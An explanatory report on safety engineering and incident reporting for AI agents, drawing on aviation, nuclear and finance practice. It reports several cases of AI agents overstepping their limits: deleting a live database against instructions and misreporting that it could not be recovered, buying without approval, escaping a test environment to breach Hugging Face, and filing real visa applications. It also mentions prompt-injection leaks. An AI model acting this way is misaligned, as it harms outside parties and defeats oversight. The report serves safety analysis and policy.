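Sometimes engineers can change the job so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't have to recognise other traffic. An airline could likewise ask customers to press a button to confirm a cancellation, so that the guard only has to check for the button press instead of working out what the customer meant. Keeping an operating domain narrow can therefore make the guard simpler, as well as reducing the number of things that can go wrong.

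Nuclear power stations use several layers of control. The control system runs the reactor, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target. Shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, and the limitation system makes them rarer. A company could similarly lower an AI agent's spending allowance when the refunds it issues look unusual, and stop the agent only if the unusual refunds continue.

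### When the guard needs AI too

A guard for a driverless car needs data on where pedestrians are, and conventional software can't find them reliably. If the data comes from the car's own AI, it will also contain the AI's mistakes. For example, if the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that hits them.

Engineers can give the guard its own way of detecting obstacles, but each option has drawbacks. Simple emergency braking can work without AI, but it is abrupt, can react to harmless objects, and covers only some kinds of crash. A second AI system with its own sensors could detect more, and it could be cruder than the main driving system because it needn't tell a cyclist from a pedestrian if it keeps the car well clear of both. But nobody can show how rarely both AI systems will miss the same obstacle.

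Bloomfield and Rushby therefore favour using both a second system and a simple emergency brake, with the brake as the last resort. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The second system detects an unknown obstacle and changes lanes, so the emergency brake isn't needed. They also propose a set of simple guards for different settings, such as dense traffic and open highway, with a separate detector to choose between them.

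Guards for AI agents have a similar difficulty with language. Conventional software is bad at judging meaning, so it struggles to tell whether a customer really asked for a cancellation or whether an email gives away a trade secret. Developers often train rules into the same model that does the work. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these built-in guardrails can help, but don't count them as independent protection, because the guardrails depend on the same reading of the situation as the action they are supposed to check. They want developers to provide connections for outside checks, which the company using the model can adapt to its own purpose. Even an outside check may lack the context to tell, for example, whether someone using a writing tool is improving their own English or disguising someone else's work.

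### Limits borrowed from other industries

Many useful limits restrict what an agent can reach, spend or destroy, whatever it is trying to do, so they can be enforced without judging what its actions mean. The first in the table, least privilege, means giving a program only the access its task requires.

| Limit | Model in another industry | Example for an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Keeping concentrated potassium off hospital wards | It can read customer records but not delete them | In use |
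| Spending cap | A broker's pre-trade limits | Its card declines anything over $200 a day | In use |
| Reversible actions | An exchange's power to cancel trades | The system keeps deleted files for 30 days | In use for files and databases, harder for payments and messages |
| Staged release | Utah's phased prescription pilot | It works on test data, then for a few customers, then for all | In use, but required scores for moving on are mainly a proposal |
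| Automatic halt | Market circuit breakers and grid relays | It stops after a set number of steps or errors | In use within single products, with no equivalent of a market-wide halt |
| Human approval | The surgical team's check before the first cut | A person confirms each payment | In use |

**Who enforces the limit** matters as much as the limit itself. In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask before buying anything, but it bought eggs without asking. In both cases the limit depended on the model following it. A database that blocks the deletion, or a bank that holds the payment until the cardholder confirms, enforces the limit even if the model ignores it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the EU Artificial Intelligence Act calls for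 something similar in high-risk systems, which must have, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system can't override.

Spending caps have to limit total spending as well as individual transactions. A limit of $100 per purchase doesn't stop an agent from making 1,000 purchases, and 20 agents that may each spend $500 a day can together spend $10,000. Knight Capital lost its money through millions of small trades. Visa's payment service for AI agents, announced in April 2025, lets cardholders set spending limits, but a company with many agents also needs a limit on their combined spending.

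An undo function works only if the agent can't destroy the means of recovery. Replit's agent deleted a database and reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but the owner got it back. Recovery might have been impossible if the agent had also had permission to delete the backups. When an action can't be undone, the next best option is to delay it. If a bank holds an agent's payments for an hour, people have that hour to notice a mistake.

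**Staged release** limits how many people a new fault can hurt. Anthropic, for example, first offered its browser agent to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Rabanser and colleagues propose that companies also set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a test environment to real work.

As with aircraft software, the strength of the evidence from a successful early stage depends on what developers knew beforehand. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support 100,000 hours of early use, and that experience supports the next stage. The confidence has to come from understanding the design, which they think is currently infeasible for AI models.

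An example from Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, shows why some systems improve very slowly. One system has 100 serious faults that each cause a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, developers will have seen nearly every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second, so fixing the faults they found would hardly change the second system's failure rate.

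**Automatic halts** can be very simple. In 2023 Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five replies per session after long sessions led to hostile and erratic answers. A halt is harder to design for an agent in the middle of a task. An agent that stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer with neither, so it needs a safe place to stop, just as a robotaxi does. Companies can also look for early signs of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording how often a car passes within a metre of a pedestrian, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hit. A rise in the number of refunds that a guard rejects could be a similar warning.

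**Human approval** means a person must agree before the system acts, while under supervision a person watches the system and can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen, who draw this distinction, recommend prior approval in critical infrastructure for decisions where an error could do major harm, such as how to restore service, and automatic action for balancing a grid within milliseconds. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a person who spends 30 seconds checking each one will need more than eight hours, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are difficult or impossible to undo and limit the rest with permissions and caps.

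Even then, the person may not have the information they need. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, points out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call or a task the agent delegated. The logs that would show that event may belong to another company.

### Do backups fail together?

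Backup systems protect an aircraft only to the extent that they fail independently. This is where aviation's methods apply least well to AI agents, because two copies of a model have the same weights, so a request that misleads one will often mislead the other.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how alike the errors of such copies are, using sets of 50 forecasting questions. The errors of agents built on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. With a correlation of ρ, N agents are worth

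N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones, so ten agents are worth about 1.4. Adding more hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.5, even with a thousand copies. When ten agents forecast together, they got 67.6% of the questions right, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the other nine agents helped.

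Using models from different companies does not rule out shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how many faults the models share, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a better test, checking how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different companies gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain.

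A majority vote among AI-written programs can reduce errors by much less than it would if the programs failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures how much of the improvement expected under independence a vote achieves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which votes among five programs achieved less than half of that improvement. If each program were wrong 10% of the time and failures were independent, a majority of five would be wrong 0.9% of the time. With half the improvement, it would be wrong 5.4% of the time, which is still much better than 10% but six times the rate that a designer who assumed independence would expect.

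Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in human programmers in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a few kinds of mistake accounted for most of the failures that the programs shared. Looking for the hard cases behind those mistakes may therefore help more than adding another version.

A reviewer model may become more likely to miss an agent's mistakes as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that more capable models make more similar errors, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. By the FAA's standard for independence, an agent and a reviewer that run on the same model would count as a single component. A conventional program that checks refund amounts would be much more likely to count as a second component.

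Agents can also pass mistakes to one another. Jenkins and colleagues want developers to study, before release, how one agent's failure could cause others that depend on it to fail. For example, if a purchasing agent records a price in the wrong currency, an invoicing agent and a budgeting agent may both act on it, even though each does its own job correctly. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this problem. As with neighbouring power grids, controlling what passes between agents helps. For instance, ordinary software can check that every price has a currency and a plausible size.

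The people who supervise the agents can also be a shared weak point. A hundred agents that all stop and wait for approval could overwhelm a small team, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

### Can an unreliable AI still improve safety?

An AI model that would be a poor replacement for a person may still be useful as a second check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument against a laboratory safety test whose creators judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Suppose a scientist spots 80% of hazards, an AI assistant spots 70%, and their misses are independent. Together they will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). If the scientist is tired and spots only half, the assistant will reduce the share of missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

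These figures are illustrations, not measurements. If the AI misses everything that the scientist misses, it adds nothing and 20% of hazards still get through. But independent errors are more plausible here than between two copies of a model, because software, unlike a scientist, doesn't get tired or stop noticing a danger it sees every day. Radpour also cites a study of doctors in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

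A bigger concern is that the scientist may pay less attention once the assistant is there. If the scientist and the assistant still miss hazards independently, the scientist's detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the pair did worse than an attentive scientist alone. But a scientist who stops looking and trusts the assistant will miss 30% of hazards instead of 20%. Radpour recognises this danger but treats false alarms as a minor nuisance. The way hospital staff override infusion-pump alerts suggests that false alarms are more serious.

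The argument also applies only to an AI that gives advice. If an assistant overlooks a hazard, a scientist who is still paying attention is no worse off than without it, but an agent that can open a valve or delete a record can create a new hazard. Rabanser and colleagues similarly write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, and fails unpredictably otherwise, may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

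## Who reports and investigates failures of AI systems?

The limits on an AI agent will sometimes fail, and engineers can strengthen them only if someone records the failure and finds out why it happened. The public learns about these failures mostly from journalists and from companies that choose to disclose them.

### What public databases record

Several organisations keep public lists of AI failures. Two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, take their cases from news articles. The AI Incident Database sorts its entries by industry, type of harm, and whether the system was still in development. These lists help researchers spot trends across companies. Wang and colleagues drew their 12 types of agent failure from two public databases.

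*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that incident lists seldom reveal causes because the journalists who report incidents can't see an agent's instructions, its log or the latest changes to its software. For example, when a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities, the AI Incident Database attributed them to "distributional bias". With more information, investigators might have learned whether the problem began with bad instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training. If so, collecting more balanced text would not have fixed it.

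Broad categories also hide differences between accidents. A self-driving car may crash because the vehicle ahead braked unexpectedly, or because the car's software misread a stop sign. Both crashes could appear in a list compiled from press reports as collisions with the same technical cause, although engineers would have to fix different parts of the software.

Near misses rarely make the news, so few appear in incident databases that rely on news reports, and not everyone agrees that they should. Wei and Heim count both harm and near misses as incidents, but note that no definition of an incident was generally accepted as of July 2025. Developers have far better evidence about their own products, but they have little incentive to publish it and cannot see their competitors' failures.

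### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's error to the supervision and management behind it. They sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

- **System factors** are properties that the agent brings to every job. They come from its training data, the feedback and methods that developers used in training, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
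- **Contextual factors** belong to one job or setting. The request may be vague, a tool may be faulty or give the agent more power than it needs, or a web page may contain false information or hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook information, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly. The name describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does.

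System or contextual factors lead to the cognitive error at the end of the chain. Suppose that in March a customer in London asks an agent to book a hotel in Boston for "5/6", meaning 5 June, and the agent books 6 May.

| Group | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | A recent update to the scaffolding converts every date to the American order | The change log, and a record of what went into and came out of the scaffolding |
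| Context | The customer's date was ambiguous, or the hotel's site accepts only American dates | The customer's request, the site's instructions for software, and its replies |
| Cognitive error | The site displayed "6 May" before payment, and the agent didn't compare it with an earlier message about a June conference | The agent's written reasoning and its actions, in order |

All three could be true at once. Investigators can find out which mattered by repeating the booking with one thing changed each time. If the agent books the right date when the customer writes "5 June", the ambiguity contributed. If it also books the right date from "5/6" with the previous scaffolding, the update contributed too. The developer could then restore the previous scaffolding, and the hotel could spell out the month. A list built from press reports would probably record only that an AI agent had booked the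 wrong date.

Investigators can't repeat a job from a written account alone, because they need the same version of the model, with the same settings and tools. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to name the versions and tools involved and include the non-sensitive parts of the log. Developers would keep the complete log and, in serious enough cases, give investigators access to the system itself.

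Logs may be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025 Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. The traveller in the example might discover the mistake only on arriving in June, when a March log kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest storing logs for longer when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. They also caution that the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match the process that produced its action, so even a complete log supports only a hypothesis about the cause.

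### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This sequence comes from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
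| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

The victim detected and announced the attack before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, knew about it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

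Many news reports described the agents as "going rogue". In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects that this treats the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the test conditions. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the phrase describes only the last link in the causal chain and omits the system and contextual factors, which are the ones a company can change.

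### What companies must report

The breach tested several new laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the duties these laws impose in the European Union and three US states. All of them apply to developers of the most powerful models, which the laws mostly identify by the computing power used in training.

| | European Union | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
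| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Trigger | A "serious incident": death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A "critical safety incident": mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Essentially the same as California |
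| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Not included | Almost entirely left out | Almost entirely left out |
| Internal testing | Unclear for models not yet on the market | Only if the event meets the trigger | Only if the event meets the trigger |

California's definition has four parts. Three require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one event. The fourth applies even if no one is injured, and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach came closest to the fourth part, but California officials said it did not meet the threshold, according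 to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Fischer and Presta write that no such breakout has yet clearly met the states' definition.

Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, had identified the same problem in August. Lawmakers had written rules for catastrophes, but the serious incidents that occurred in testing and training posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

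OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach. The AI Act may not have required this, because the breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU's vague reporting duty was more effective in this case than California's exact deadline, because it led OpenAI to contact a regulator that could ask for more information. This outcome depended on OpenAI choosing to report, and another company might read the same definition and decide not to. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or regular sharing of lessons with other developers.

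Stricter deadlines would not have helped much here. A 72-hour limit that began when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July would have expired on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident. The longer delay came before 20 July, and none of these deadlines limits it. Anthropic had a similar delay after one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. The company didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October.

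In other cases the company knew about the failure but delayed reporting it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A reporting deadline would address these cases if the rule covered such incidents. Cases where the company discovers the failure late need a different remedy, such as a duty to monitor agents during tests.

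### Washington asks for disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, but in October 2026 the White House demanded that they do. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a disclosure by Anthropic prompted the demand. One of the company's models was supposed to practise filling in a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them.

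The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The demand is broader than any of the state laws, but it isn't clear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were the standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their guidance defines two kinds of event:

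- **A control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
- **A control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. The visa applications were only a control incident, while the Hugging Face breach was also a cyberattack. If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, this isn't a control incident under the guidance, because the outsider directed the agent's actions.

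The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, reconstruct what the AI agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. They also offer channels for reporting both kinds of event. The practices therefore cover near misses and internal testing, the two areas that the state laws handle worst, but compliance is voluntary.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they were carrying this out. An attack by a company's own agent on someone else doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, but the Forum's *Information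 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach, lists autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for timely warnings. Airlines run a comparable exchange, but they also share the information with the FAA.

### An inquiry on the company's terms

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. METR tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Two of its staff and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to a statement by METR reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI traced the events leading to the breach back to May. OpenAI could redact their report. METR stated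 that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

According to *METR DFIR Role*, by the critic Ottenheimer (2026), the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. On their first two visits, the researchers worked from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they got the full set only on the third. They could not use the unreleased model that had played the main part. Some of the agents' records were also unreliable.

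METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. OpenAI chose the investigators and the questions, and could have refused an inquiry altogether. The NTSB also depends on manufacturers for data and expertise, but it decides what to investigate and can compel them to provide evidence. Ottenheimer compares the arrangement to giving a Boeing lobbyist an NTSB badge, which reflects this real difference but is unfair to the researchers, who disclosed the terms themselves and published 91 pages.

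### Proposals for better reports

GovAI made seven recommendations in response to this and other incidents. All seven have counterparts in older industries, and the Hugging Face breach shows why most of them matter.

| Recommendation | Model elsewhere | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Air traffic controllers' mandatory reports of close calls | Even an actual breach fell below California's threshold |
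| Include training, testing and internal use | The NTSB's inquiry into Uber's prototype car | The agents were taking part in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of the most serious events | The NTSB | OpenAI commissioned the inquiry |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Aircraft registration numbers | Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Flight recorders, and the audit trail for US share trading | OpenAI selected the first transcripts that investigators saw |
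| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | The FAA's waiver of penalties for pilots who report to NASA | A claimant could cite OpenAI's admission about early signals |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | NASA's alerts, and the NTSB's tracking of replies | OpenAI announced changes, but no rule made an outsider check them |

The proposal on near misses goes further than most of the industries that Wei and Heim reviewed, which leave such reports voluntary. Some near misses may be easier to define for AI agents than in aviation. If ordinary software blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, the software records the time and cause, and a reporting rule could refer to that record. If an agent sends a foolish but permitted email, there is no such record, so reporting it would still depend on someone noticing.

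### What an investigator would need

METR had set out its own proposals on 28 July, before its inquiry at OpenAI. It wants companies to track all incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the causes in training and assess whether the company's planned fixes addressed them.

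Most of the access that METR asks for has a counterpart in an air accident inquiry:

| Access to AI systems and staff | Counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | Simulator sessions and tests on identical parts |
| Complete transcripts, or a copy of the environment in which the agents worked | Flight recorders and wreckage |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews with crews, mechanics and controllers |
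| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Maintenance records and earlier reports of the same fault |
| Retraining a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | No close counterpart |

METR considers the last item helpful but not essential. Retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators might have to retrain a smaller one and argue that the result also applies to the large one.

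METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. The NTSB works similarly, usually publishing a preliminary report within weeks and its conclusions a year or more later. Measured against METR's list, the August inquiry was narrow. Its investigators had transcripts and spoke with staff, but they did not cover how the behaviour originated in training and had no access to the main model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees, according to Singh. This can help future investigators, but either company can withdraw its promise.

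### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, propose a federal investigator that wouldn't need the company's consent. Their proposal, reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, is modelled on the NTSB. The investigator would have the power to demand documents and testimony, staff able to examine AI systems, and authority to work with outside experts such as METR. Arnold and Llerena argue that no agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency that would receive mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents that the law doesn't cover, and reports from the public.

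Congress can already investigate AI failures. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. He also chaired a hearing on 30 September. METR's president, Painter (2026), told the senators in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. A committee can demand answers in public, but it has no permanent staff of engineers who could rerun a model, and its members have political reasons to assign blame.

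In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The closest precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. But it could not compel evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign. A new board would be closer to the NTSB if Congress gave it subpoena power, full-time investigators and protection from dismissal.

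*Congress moves at tech pace* describes a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent verification before anything goes wrong. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four co-sponsors from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the breach. OpenAI supports the verification requirement. Such checks resemble certification more than accident investigation. Aviation needs both because a certified design can still contain a fatal mistake, as the 737 MAX showed.

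### Objections

Companies have good reason to fear these inquiries, because investigators may need to see training data, internal code or an unreleased model, all of which competitors would like to have. Arnold and Llerena propose protecting confidential information by law, opening an inquiry only after defined triggers, limiting it to the incident in question, and putting one agency in charge so that companies don't face several inquiries at once. Manufacturers already show the NTSB their designs on similar terms. Ezell and colleagues add that investigators can work on the company's premises, as METR did, so that confidential material stays there. These protections are open to abuse if the company decides what is confidential, because it can also remove what is merely embarrassing. An independent agency should therefore decide, after hearing the company's case.

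A detailed report can also help attackers repeat a breach. Software companies deal with this by fixing a flaw before its discoverer publishes the details. Researchers who found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data reported the flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it. An AI investigator could likewise tell other developers first and the public later, but it would hold sensitive material in the meantime, which could make it a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

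Liability is the most difficult objection to reporting because, as Hoefer points out, an honest account of what engineers knew and when can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as other engineers. GovAI therefore wants to try out legal protection for early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes similar protection along with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. Pilots who report to NASA have a comparable arrangement with the FAA.

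Offering legal protection in exchange for reports may be worse for the public when it covers AI companies. A pilot who stays silent risks losing a licence, so the FAA can offer protection in return for a report. Fischer and Presta write that AI companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack others, partly because the main US law on computer intrusion requires proof of intent. If so, broad protection would remove much of the little accountability that exists. Narrower protection would keep a company's report out of court but let victims prove their case with other evidence, much as US law does with NTSB reports.

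Too many trivial reports could also hide the important ones, as has happened in some hospitals. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 sets off a warning. That makes 36,500 warnings a year, fewer than the number of reports NASA's aviation system handles. But ten such developers would produce 365,000, more than three times what NASA received in 2019. Regulators could require individual reports only when an agent defeats a control or affects someone outside the company, and regular totals of everything else. They could also group related events, so that the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, would need only one report.

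Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse reports of AI failures. Government salaries are part of the problem. Ottenheimer quotes a METR job advertisement offering a computer forensics specialist $402,048 to $578,583 a year, at least twice the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale. IAPS proposes that governments fund the necessary staff, and Arnold and Llerena propose bringing in outside experts. The NTSB has the same shortage of expertise and relies on engineers from the companies involved. AI has so few specialists that many potential investigators will have worked for a developer or hope to, so an agency would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

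### Open models and everyday harms

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the new laws focus on the wrong systems. Whether New York's RAISE Act covers a model depends partly on the computing power used to train it, but the danger from an agent also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. A small model that can move money may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices.

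Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, usually don't know who is running them and have no logs to search. OpenAI, by contrast, could search its own logs for its agents' activity. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend along the whole chain, from the developer to the companies that build and run agents. US pesticide reporting similarly draws on many sources. Wider duties would reach a bank or a hospital that uses an open model. They would not reach someone who runs one at home to commit fraud and then deletes the files, so the police would have to find that person.

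Most people are far more likely to encounter an ordinary failure, such as a wrong hotel booking or a bad answer about medicine, than an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The four laws' duties on powerful models would not require a company to report one wrong booking, and they should not. But if 50,000 customers lost their rooms because of the same faulty update, no single complaint would reveal the pattern. CSET's proposal for reports from the public could help to find it if the form included fields for the agent, version and tools involved. Matias and Zhang point out that no standard for such reports exists yet, so two agencies that receive complaints about the same fault may have no way to match them.
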